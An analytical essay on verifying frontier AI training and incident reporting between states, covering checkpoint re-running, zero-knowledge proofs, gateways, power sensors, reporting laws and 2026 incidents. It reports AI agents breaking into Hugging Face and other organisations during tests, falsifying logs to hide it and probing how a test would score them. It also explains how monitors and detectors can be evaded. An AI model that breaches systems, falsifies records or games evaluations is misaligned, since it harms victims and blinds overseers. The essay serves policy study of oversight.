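Computers round their numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. If a machine keeps three significant figures, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. AI chips split sums among thousands of small processors, which may finish in a different order each time. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that these small differences can build up over a whole run and produce different weights. Short segments limit this build-up because each one starts from a saved checkpoint.

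The usual answer is to accept a near match. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that uses hashes to show that nobody has altered the records, then accepts a repeated computation if its result falls within a set numerical tolerance. The tolerance is hard to choose. If an honest segment failed one time in a thousand, a completely truthful host would still have a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 300 checks. A looser tolerance would reduce false alarms but make cheating harder to detect.

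Engineers can also try to remove the differences. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, note that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that gives identical results every time, supposedly with little loss of speed. For training, however, *OVIG* (2026) describes exact repetition as difficult to deploy in systems tuned for speed. If a treaty required exact repetition, hosts would probably have to accept some slower training.

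### How many segments to check

If a share *f* of the segments is false and the body checks *n* of them at random, the chance that it finds at least one false segment is:

detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a share f of the segments is false, each check misses with probability 1 − f, and the body fails to detect the falsehood only if every check misses. With 1 per cent of segments false and 300 checks, the chance that all of them miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the body has about a 95 per cent chance of detection. Keeping that chance at 95 per cent takes roughly 3/f checks, so the number rises as the false share shrinks. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200 checks, which would catch a false share of 0.1 per cent about 96 per cent of the time.

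The formula doesn't depend on the total number of segments, which limits the computing needed for the check. Suppose the run used 100,000 chips for 90 days and the host saved 10,000 checkpoints. Repeating 300 segments would take 3 per cent of the original computing, or another 90 days on a trusted cluster of 3,000 chips. If the host saved 100,000 checkpoints, the segments would be shorter and the same cluster would finish in nine days. But at a terabyte each, those checkpoints would fill 100 petabytes of storage.

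Random checks are poor at finding a single false segment. A host that wants to hide how a model began its training could join the first half of a harmless run to the second half of the real one, so that only the join is false. If one segment in 10,000 is false, 300 random checks will find it 3 per cent of the time. Baker and colleagues instead recommend running tests that need little compute on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights. *ReplayAudit* (2026) studies a related way to choose which segments get the checks that need more compute, ranking them by the model's recorded error and by how far its weights moved.

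A host could also fake training with a program that copies finished weights from a file labelled as training data. Rerunning the segment would reproduce the result exactly, so the body has to examine the code and data as well. Other tricks depend on feeding in data in a carefully chosen order, and requiring a verifiably random order would defeat them. That rule doesn't suit methods in which a model generates its own training data as it learns. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that experimental tests of these defences have been limited.

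A pass also does not show that the run was permitted. Once the body knows it has the real model, it can test the model's safety in the same room, though it still has to choose good tests.

These checks cover only the machines that the host has declared. If the host trained a second model in a secret data centre, the supervising body would have no hash for that run and no segment to draw. It would still see 300 perfect matches, just as it would with an honest host.

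### Proofs that need no shared room

Zero-knowledge proofs come closest to what a supervising body limited to reading reports would want. The host's own computers would produce a short certificate that a hidden file satisfies a stated mathematical relation. Anyone can check the certificate quickly without seeing the file or repeating the work. The supervising body would not need a trusted cluster or have to trust the host's chips, because a false claim would almost certainly fail the check.

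In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the auditor sees the model's declared design, some test text, a commitment to the weights and a claimed score, but not the weights themselves. Although *zkLLMPoT* has the words "proof of training" in its title, *ReplayAudit* describes it as a study of properties of the final checkpoint. A certificate for one score is useful, but it proves much less than a certificate for every step that produced the model.

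According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), the main obstacle is the computing resources the host needs to produce the certificates. Systems already exist for proving steps of fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model. Training a large model from scratch takes far more steps, and each step requires far more computation. *OVIG* describes current proof systems as resource-intensive and difficult to deploy at that scale. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, calls proving training substantially harder than proving inference, the work of answering users. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* found that computer memory limits what a host can prove before data transfer limits how fast it can prove it. It also found that no single part of the process uses most of the resources, so one improvement probably won't remove the obstacle.

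A proof also establishes only the exact claim as written. Daley observes that a well-specified protocol can limit what leaks, but people must still decide how much remaining risk a government should accept and who should judge ambiguous evidence.

### What else did the declared machines do?

Even if every declared run is genuine, the host may also have used the same chips for something else. Adding up chip time is one way to check. If the host's chips could have done 9 million chip-days of work and the declared jobs, when tested, account for 8.5 million, the host has to explain the other half million. It could say that the chips were idle or broken, and instruments might show whether that was true.

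Cankaya and colleagues propose placing a gateway on every data line between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway would hash all traffic, and the supervising body could later ask the host to produce the data behind any hash for checking in a secure facility. Optical splitters, which passively divide a beam of light, would let the host see that only hashes reached the supervising body. The gateway would also overwrite spare fields in the traffic that could carry hidden messages, using random numbers. To generate these, the host and the supervising body would each commit to a number, then reveal it and combine the two, so that neither could control the result.

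Hidden work could continue inside the building, but the host would struggle to get the results out. The biggest remaining leak is the AI system's answers to users. If the check that re-runs those answers tolerates small differences, the host can use them to encode about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of one). A site with 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. A host that faked hardware failures to send signals would manage only about 1,000 bits a day. But if a model did forbidden research inside the site, the host might need to send out only the conclusions, which could be short.

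The gateway was still a design when Cankaya and colleagues published it. Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical line at the edge of a data centre runs at 100 billion. However, they cite industrial equipment that already works at such speeds. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

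Monitors inside the data centre would reveal more. Baker and colleagues discuss tapping the connections between servers or between chips, but the fastest connections use proprietary parts that manufacturers would have to redesign. Scher and Thiergart prefer a simpler physical limit. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections but only a very slow connection to everything else, which could carry answers to users but would be too slow for joint training with other groups. Inspectors could check this without reading any code, but they would need access to the hardware.

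### Watching the power supply

Electricity meter readings don't pass through the host's software, so they are harder to fake than a chip's own usage counters. But the energy needed for a calculation varies. Suppose a host declares 100 units of work, each of which could legitimately use between 1 and 1.5 joules. A reading of 150 joules would be consistent with that declaration. If the host does the declared work at 1 joule a unit, it has 50 joules left over. That is enough for another 100 units of hidden work at half a joule each, if the machine has time for them.

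Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured energy use on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a power meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity over that period. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a coarser number format, which the chip processes faster than the declared one. The worst case assumes the host has every advantage at once, which may be impossible in practice. But a schedule that matched the expected energy use still hid work equal to at least 0.41 times the machine's capacity.

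Under the tightest restrictions considered, which included re-running the declared work under the conditions observed on site, the limit fell to 0.059. Across 100,000 such chips, that would still equal the full-time work of 5,900. A power meter is therefore much more useful alongside re-running than in place of it.

A sensor may be better at recognising what kind of work a chip is doing. Earlier detectors learned from examples of training and reached 97 or 98 per cent accuracy, but one caught only 43 per cent of training under a disguise it hadn't seen. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded the electric current of one H200 chip during permitted work and built a detector that flagged anything that looked different. It caught at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training, under all five disguises he tried.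 In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds.

The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If 100,000 chips each had such a sensor and the rate held, the supervising body would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, and the body could set a stricter threshold. Still, the test doesn't show that the method would work in a large data centre. The test used a very small model, and Kimpson didn't test a host that adapted its disguises to the detector.

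The recording of permitted work is another weak point, because someone has to make it on the host's chips. If the recording leaves out idle time, the detector treats idle chips as suspicious and raises the alarm almost constantly, so the mistake is obvious. Sabotage can be much harder to notice. In Kimpson's test, adding 18 five-second stretches of training to the recordings that set the alarm threshold reduced detection of one kind of hidden training to zero. A host would need only a minute and a half of unsupervised access at the right moment to do this. A routine test wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the detector still recognised ordinary training.

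### Chips that sign their own reports

A chip could also provide evidence of its own work. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved basic software. That software could record which program and data the chip used, and sign the record with a secret key stored in the hardware. A counter that can't run backwards would show whether the host had deleted a report. Chips could also help prove their location by answering signals from servers around the world, since a fast enough reply shows that the chip is near the server that sent the signal.

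Many AI chips already have a related feature, the secure enclosure. It runs a program that both sides have approved and keeps the data hidden from everyone, including the owner of the machine. In principle, an enclosure could replace the guarded room. The UK government's AI Security Institute has used this feature to pilot confidential safety tests with Anthropic, an AI company, and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology.

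On-chip methods could eventually be the most precise, because they record the computation directly. But the reports are signed with a secret key, and anyone who extracts it can sign false ones. Hardware security has a poor record against opponents far weaker than a state. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student broke an Intel security component with a laptop in 2020, and that 55 flaws were reported in 2024 across Intel's and AMD's security technologies. Engineers often can't fix such flaws after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

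### Three surveys of the methods

Baker and colleagues divide verification methods into six layers. Three are technical: features built into chips, network monitors, and physical sensors combined with re-running. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They argue that each layer, fully developed, could verify an agreement by itself, so a host would have to defeat all six. But the technical layers are not fully independent, because network monitors and sensors would both need secure chips to analyse their data and protection against tampering. A failure in the chips or the protection could therefore weaken both layers. In their paper, a draft for informal review, they also expect that hosts could get round the technical layers until there is substantial further research.

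Scher and Thiergart organise their survey around what a treaty might require. They ask how to locate AI chips, how to show that known chips aren't doing a large training run, and how to confirm that a safety test used the right model. This makes it easier to see where physical access can replace missing technology. For example, counting chips in person achieves much the same as using chips that report their own location. A supervising body with no right of entry can't use physical access this way, so it would have to wait for the technology.

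Scholars from both countries wrote *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published in November. It distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treats the three as complementary. Zero-knowledge proofs and re-running seem to be proof-based, while monitors and special chips seem to be infrastructure-based. The division helps here because a host that refuses oversight might still offer proofs. Shih, Song and colleagues also say that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

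All three surveys identify a use for technical evidence, but none presents it as ready to replace people. Neither does *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers, which says that self-reporting does not replace the need for external oversight.

### Is this inspection under another name?

Methods of verifying a host's reports differ greatly in how much access they need. A right to install and service a sensor in the host's data centre, for example, is itself an inspection right.

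| Method | Access to the host's data centre | Equipment the supervising body must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | None | Its own computer |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | None | Its own computer |
| Re-running segments | None, if the trusted cluster is elsewhere | The chips in the trusted cluster |
| Network gateway | Fitting it, and checking that no other line exists | Its own parts of the gateway |
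| Power and current sensors | Fitting them, and recording permitted work | The sensors and the recordings |
| Signed reports from chips | Random checks for tampering | The host's chips |

The first three could work for a host that admits nobody to its data centres, if it agreed to take its records to a neutral place. These methods would mostly show that its declarations were correct. Commitments take so little effort that the host could start making them immediately, and they would still be useful if it later allowed more access. When Iran's cameras stopped, the IAEA was unsure how much it could rely on the existing recordings. A host that had sent hashes of its files every week couldn't rewrite the old ones without anyone noticing.

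The methods that search for hidden work on declared machines all need some access, and sometimes a lot. The gateway is useful only if it controls the only route for data out of the building. Someone has to rule out a forgotten cable, a radio transmitter or a signal sent through the power supply, which could mean searching more places than counting chips would.

A host's own staff could install the instruments, and the supervising body could ask for a random sample back to take apart. That would show whether the sampled devices were genuine, but not whether the staff had connected them to the right chips. A host might still prefer visits by technicians to general inspections, because the technicians could follow a fixed route and do an agreed job, much as the sensor at the Soviet missile factory measured only what the INF Treaty required.

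Seven of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include inspectors, including three of the four that use cryptographic proof of training. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues provides for re-running declared work to check it, but the host must switch the chips off if the available methods can't give enough assurance. On-site inspectors, or another approved method, would then confirm that the chips stayed off.

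### Who could trust the host's chips?

American companies probably designed most of the chips the United States would use as host, and many of China's may come from Huawei. Either government could press a company to add a secret weakness to its chips. The supervising body could strip sample chips layer by layer and compare them with the published design, if the company agreed to publish it. But a 2026 review of such methods, cited by Cankaya and colleagues, concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary could, for example, change the chemical treatment of individual transistors or replace a whole piece of silicon inside its package.

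Even a chip from an honest manufacturer isn't safe once it is in the host's building, because the host has years to attack it in private and needs to extract the key only once.

Separate verification hardware is easier to trust because it can be simple, slow and open to examination by both sides. Cankaya and colleagues remove the need for any processor that both sides trust. The supervising body and the host each use their own equipment to monitor the same beam of light through splitters. The supervising body would still have to know that the cable carrying this light was the only one.

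## What do states and developers report about AI today, and how reliably?

Companies and governments now report on AI using much simpler evidence than hashes or sensors. Usually a company describes its own conduct, and an authority or the public reads the description.

### Companies report, mostly to governments

The nearest thing to an international reporting system is the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 group of rich democracies began in 2023. Developers, rather than the states that host them, can choose to answer a standard questionnaire about how they assess risks, secure their models and handle incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, has published the answers since 2025 but doesn't verify them. As with the League's questionnaire, a reader can easily spot an unanswered question. But the Hiroshima Process has no hearing like the one where the League's Commission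 could question the mandatory power's representative about the gap.

The European Union has much stronger powers. Under its AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation for the European Commission. Makers of the most capable models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, must also report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models directly or through experts it appoints, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, including for incorrect or incomplete answers.

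Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can question an American company directly because the company wants to sell in Europe. This is probably the closest existing case to an outside body with the power to question a programme in another state. But the Act exempts AI built solely for military, defence or national security purposes, and mostly doesn't apply to models that never reach the European market. A company could therefore avoid many of the Commission's questions about its most capable model by using it only internally.

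California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use.

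The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition includes losing control of a model when this causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, could break into another company's computers without meeting the definition. The law also exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so a foreign government may see only the anonymised annual summaries due from 2027.

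On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a voluntary White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). No court can enforce the accord, and other governments don't automatically receive an auditor's findings about a company.

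Nine governments and nine companies signed a broader text in Paris on 9 November. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to be able to shut models down even during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

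The signatories were more cautious about incidents, recognising the value of sharing timely information among companies and governments and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The governments of the United States and China did not sign, nor did Google and Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

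| Arrangement | Who reports | Who receives the report | Legal duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Process | Developers | The OECD, then the public | No |
| EU AI Act | Companies | The European Commission | Yes |
| California law | Companies | A state emergency office | Yes |
| White House accord | Companies | Auditors and company boards | No |
| Paris declaration | Companies and governments | One another, by means still to be settled | No |
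| US–China incident channel | Governments | Each other | No known duty |

Governments do some of the reporting only in the last two rows, and neither arrangement sends their reports to an international body.

### The US–China incident channel

Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in late September. Their governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, which American officials call the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The next meeting is due by November. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

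Some commentators compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an Indian newspaper commentary, accepts the comparison only in part, because both sides in 1963 understood what a nuclear incident looked like. They also had some means of detecting one themselves. A country under attack by a runaway AI agent might see only an ordinary hacking attempt, with no indication that an AI company across the Pacific had lost control of the agent.

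Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American state broadcaster, that the US and Chinese governments would each first have to require their big AI companies to report serious incidents to them. The two governments could then agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. California's law requires some of this reporting, but the reports go to a state emergency office, not to the federal officials who would contact Beijing.

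The experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold could produce frequent warnings about minor break-ins, while a high one could allow a government to say nothing about an early failure that later turned out to matter.

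Even a well-defined incident channel would be a poor substitute for periodic reports. The supervising body can tell when a host misses an annual deadline, but a year without incident reports may mean that there were no incidents, that the host did not notice them, or that it did not want to mention them.

### What November settled

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that the United States and China would be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), which the Russian state outlet Sputnik published on 11 November. He also expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges could make their reports easier to compare, but wouldn't oblige either country to hand over test results. Six days later, there were still no public details on who would staff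 the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The clearest claim of an agreement came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the two leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

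Bessent's own wording varied. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover an AI system choosing a single target, while the second might cover only the order to begin a campaign. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which reported a much more general statement, that Xi had called for AI to remain under human control. If either government later accused the other of breaking the agreement, they would first have to establish its terms.

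Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, although he had previously argued that regulation would help China. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. None of these announcements set a threshold for using the incident channel or gave either country a way to check the other's warnings.

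### A leader's refusal and a call for verification

After the September summit, Trump explained why he would share little with China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also said "I'm not looking to open it up" and put the American lead at a year or more.

This is close to what the reporting game predicts for a host that believes it is far ahead. The evidence is limited, because Trump was talking about sharing with a rival, not reporting to a neutral body. He had also just agreed to an incident channel, so he evidently thought some warnings were compatible with keeping a lead. But VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", so it is hard to imagine his government volunteering detailed declarations to an international agency.

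Trump also said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he carried this out, more of the world's most advanced computing would be in one host state. Other governments could inspect or shut down fewer American-owned data centres under their own laws, and would depend more on what the US government told them.

Five days before Trump's September remarks, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal at UN headquarters in New York, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to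 assess the risks, and they asked governments to share reports of serious safety incidents.

The signatories also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a body that would verify compliance, but the original wording commits the signatories to less, because an institution could enable verification just by giving states a common reporting form and leaving them to check one another. The Call isn't binding, creates no agency and sets no technical thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

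Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb also favoured a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because of the UN connection. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian report of Stubb's interview with POLITICO, took this as a reference to Trump's dislike of the UN.

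The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India didn't sign the Call, though Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris declaration seven weeks later. A supervising body made up only of the Call's signatories would have little to supervise unless the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, joined or their companies cooperated.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks a global agreement is the wrong priority. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that negotiations would take years while the companies carried on, and that the EU and the United States could already hold them to account under existing law. This is a good point about companies, which the European Commission can already fine for giving false answers. But his remedy depends on a government being willing to prosecute its own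 leading firms, and it would do little about a programme the government runs itself.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

Several AI developers had to account for serious incidents in 2026, so outsiders can compare when the events happened with when they were disclosed. The best-documented case concerns Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software for other developers.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), which it published on 26 August. If a supervising body had asked OpenAI on 16 July for a list of incidents, an honest answer might have left this one out.

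A reporting deadline that runs from discovery allows for such delays. If the intrusion had counted as a critical safety incident under California's law, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it, 15 days after discovering it on 20 July and 24 days after the attack began. A company that monitored its agents less closely could have discovered the incident later and still met its deadline.

VOA, drawing on Reuters, adds that the agents tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs. An AI system under investigation can sometimes alter the records its developer's report will depend on. Chinese officials may not have known about the workshops that made CFC-11, but those workshops did not write the officials' records. When a system can alter records, independent records kept by the victim, or logs the system can't change, are much better evidence than another assurance from the developer.

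### The Australian portal and Anthropic's tests

VOA also mentions that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In this account, the public statement came from the affected government rather than from the United States, where OpenAI is based. VOA doesn't say when the access happened or when it was discovered, so its account can't show how quickly OpenAI noticed or whether it told Australia before Australia spoke publicly. One of a supervising body's first questions would be how Australia learned of the breach, because a government that relies on the company's report is not an independent witness, as it would be if its own monitoring had found the breach.

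Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models, one of them internal, had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April, as the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The company disclosed the breaches before anyone else did, but at least three months after the earliest test. The dates don't show how much of that time passed before Anthropic noticed the breaches and how much passed afterwards. The difference matters because slow detection would call for better monitoring, and slow disclosure for a stricter duty to report.

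Anthropic's disclosure came ten days after OpenAI linked its own agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. The earlier case may have prompted Anthropic to search its records or made silence look riskier. Meta also revealed that its models had hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. One company's disclosure can put pressure on others, but the order of events alone doesn't show how much it did so here.

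In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The July list was therefore either incomplete when Anthropic published it or out of date within six weeks. A host state that forwarded the July list to an international body would have left out the fourth incident too, without concealing anything.

### What an outside investigator added

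METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published its own findings on the Hugging Face intrusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), on the same day as OpenAI's report. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It also judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test would score them, not to steal the answers.

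This gave readers an outside view of how many agents took part and what they were trying to do. A developer has an interest in describing its agents' behaviour in the least alarming way, so an outside reading of the messages is a check on its account.

METR has no legal power to make a company hand over records, so its access depended on consent. It was better placed than the League's Commission, which usually saw only the mandatory power's account, but much worse placed than an IAEA inspector with a right of entry. Readers have good reason to trust METR's judgement of the records it examined, but less reason to assume that a brief investigation could establish whether those records were complete.

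Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a more permanent arrangement in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wanted AI companies to embed third-party evaluators, and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator might learn of an incident while the company was still deciding whether to announce it. M. J. Fortie had similarly asked the League to station an impartial observer in Tanganyika.

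The contrast between Soviet inspectors and foreign observers on whaling ships suggests that an observer's independence depends heavily on who can dismiss them. An embedded evaluator who chose which records to examine, and could publish without the company's permission, would be a serious check on the company. If the company controlled both access to records and publication, the evaluator might mainly help the company understand itself. In either case, the evaluator would report to an international body only if the company or the host state agreed.

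### The incidents nobody disclosed

These cases can't show what share of incidents companies report, because outsiders learn of an incident only if someone discloses it. Three known incidents might be all that occurred or only a tenth of them.

A supervising body could roughly estimate how many incidents go unreported if it had two independent lists. Suppose companies disclose eight incidents and victims separately report six, four of which are also on the companies' list. The companies disclosed two-thirds of the incidents that victims reported. If they disclosed the same share of all incidents, the total would be 12. The two lists together contain ten, so about two would be missing from both.

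But the lists are rarely independent. A company may disclose an incident because the victim has already made it public, which increases the overlap between the lists and makes the estimated total too low. Some incidents also have no outside victim. If an agent escaped its controls but stayed within the company's network, nobody outside the company would have anything to report. The Trusteeship Council learned about the fallout from Bravo because it reached inhabited islands, and the AI incidents similarly became visible when they affected other organisations' computers.

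The companies also faced pressure from customers, investors, competitors and, in OpenAI's case, a victim that had already spoken. A state programme might escape such pressure. A government that ran the same tests in secret could classify the results and forbid its staff to discuss them. If its agents broke into an organisation, that organisation might then find the damage without ever learning who had caused it.

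## How could a supervising body be designed without inspection rights?

Some of the worst gaps in earlier reporting systems had little to do with the lack of inspectors. The League of Nations made inhabitants of its mandated territories send complaints through the government they were accusing, and few officials read the annual returns under the Biological Weapons Convention. A host that refuses to admit inspectors might still accept firm deadlines, direct questions and a way for its engineers to contact the supervising body.

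### What the host declares, and when

The most detailed reporting rules so far are in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit. Their treaty provides for inspectors, but much of its reporting system could work without them. Each member would submit a register of its AI chips within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register would give the location of each cluster, the type, number and serial numbers of its chips, and how they are connected. Members would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. They would also keep counting broken chips until the treaty's technical body certified their destruction. Otherwise a host could explain any shortfall by saying the missing chips had failed.

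Training runs need a separate rule. Scher and colleagues propose that members report every run above 10²² FLOP before it starts. The 71,000-chip site in the earlier illustration could finish a run of that size every six minutes, while a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take it about six weeks. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, a small staff could read every report, but the host could do a great deal of training without reporting it. A body without inspectors might ask for individual reports on the largest runs and quarterly totals for the rest.

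The host should also sign a statement that its list of sites is complete and, if it reports no incidents, that it knows of none. If a site later turns out to be missing from the list, the host has made a false statement and can't claim that nobody asked.

The rules have to cover military data centres too, or a host could leave out the most worrying one and still report truthfully. Scher and colleagues would keep sensitive sites within the treaty but allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. A reporting regime could make a similar concession by asking only for a military site's location and power capacity.

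### Who sits on the body and who asks the questions

Independent experts could question the host and publish their findings without a vote, while member states would decide on penalties. The experts would have the League Commission's freedom to criticise, and the penalties would come from governments, which alone have the power to impose them. The host should not be able to veto the findings or the penalties.

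The MIRI draft fails this test for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. They would initially be the only members of its Executive Council, which decides by consensus. A challenge inspection needs the council's approval, so either country could block one on its own territory. A smaller member state, without intelligence services like theirs, would then have few other ways to check on them.

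Recruiting experts will be difficult. Leklem and Maheshwari put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A supervising body could borrow staff from the companies, but they might share the assumptions of the people they questioned, as the former colonial governors on the League's Commission did.

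The host state should have deadlines for answering questions as well as for submitting reports. The League's Commission often had to wait for the next annual report for an answer. Under the MIRI draft, a member would have to acknowledge a query within 36 hours and answer it within five days, half the maximum the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The body should also be able to ask for answers from an engineer who worked on the project, because a diplomat may not know them.

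### A direct line for staff and outsiders

Anyone with evidence should be able to send it directly to the supervising body. Scher and colleagues would let people report anonymously, void contract terms that forbid it, and treat retaliation as a separate treaty violation. Other members would offer asylum and safe passage to whistleblowers and their families. The draft leaves out cash rewards, which might look like paying citizens to betray their country.

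The body should also accept evidence from banned groups and judge it on its merits, because a government can outlaw the organisations that complain about it, as France did under trusteeship.

### What it publishes and what outside data it uses

Like the League's Commission, an AI body could publish its questions and the host's answers, along with a list of any questions left unanswered. It would have to be more careful than the Commission about publishing addresses. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, reports that attackers struck large data centres in the Gulf this year on the grounds that their computing supported one side's military operations. The body could keep locations confidential and publish national totals.

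The supervising body's founding agreement should let it use evidence from any source, including satellite companies, chip makers and member states. It should also forbid the host state to jam satellites or disguise its sites. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted similar rules without allowing on-site inspections. In the treaties that Leklem and Maheshwari examined, all ten clauses against interfering with national technical means (a state's own satellites and other remote monitoring), and all seven against concealment, came from agreements between two states, so including them in a treaty with many members would be new.

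### After a late, false or missing report

A late report should have consequences that take effect without a vote. The body could announce the missed deadline the next day. After a month, members could hold back an agreed benefit, such as deliveries of chip-making equipment, until the report arrived. As in the reporting game, a penalty that might never come would deter much less.

The body would need to use judgement in punishing false reports, because some will be honest mistakes. A host that corrected an error before anyone asked about it could escape punishment, while one that corrected it only after a query would have to report more often. The body should limit how many corrections go unpunished, because a host could amend its report many times without making it complete, as Syria did with its chemical weapons declaration. The heaviest penalties should be for leaving out a site or a large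 training run, because the body is least likely to discover those omissions.

### Five declared sites and a possible sixth

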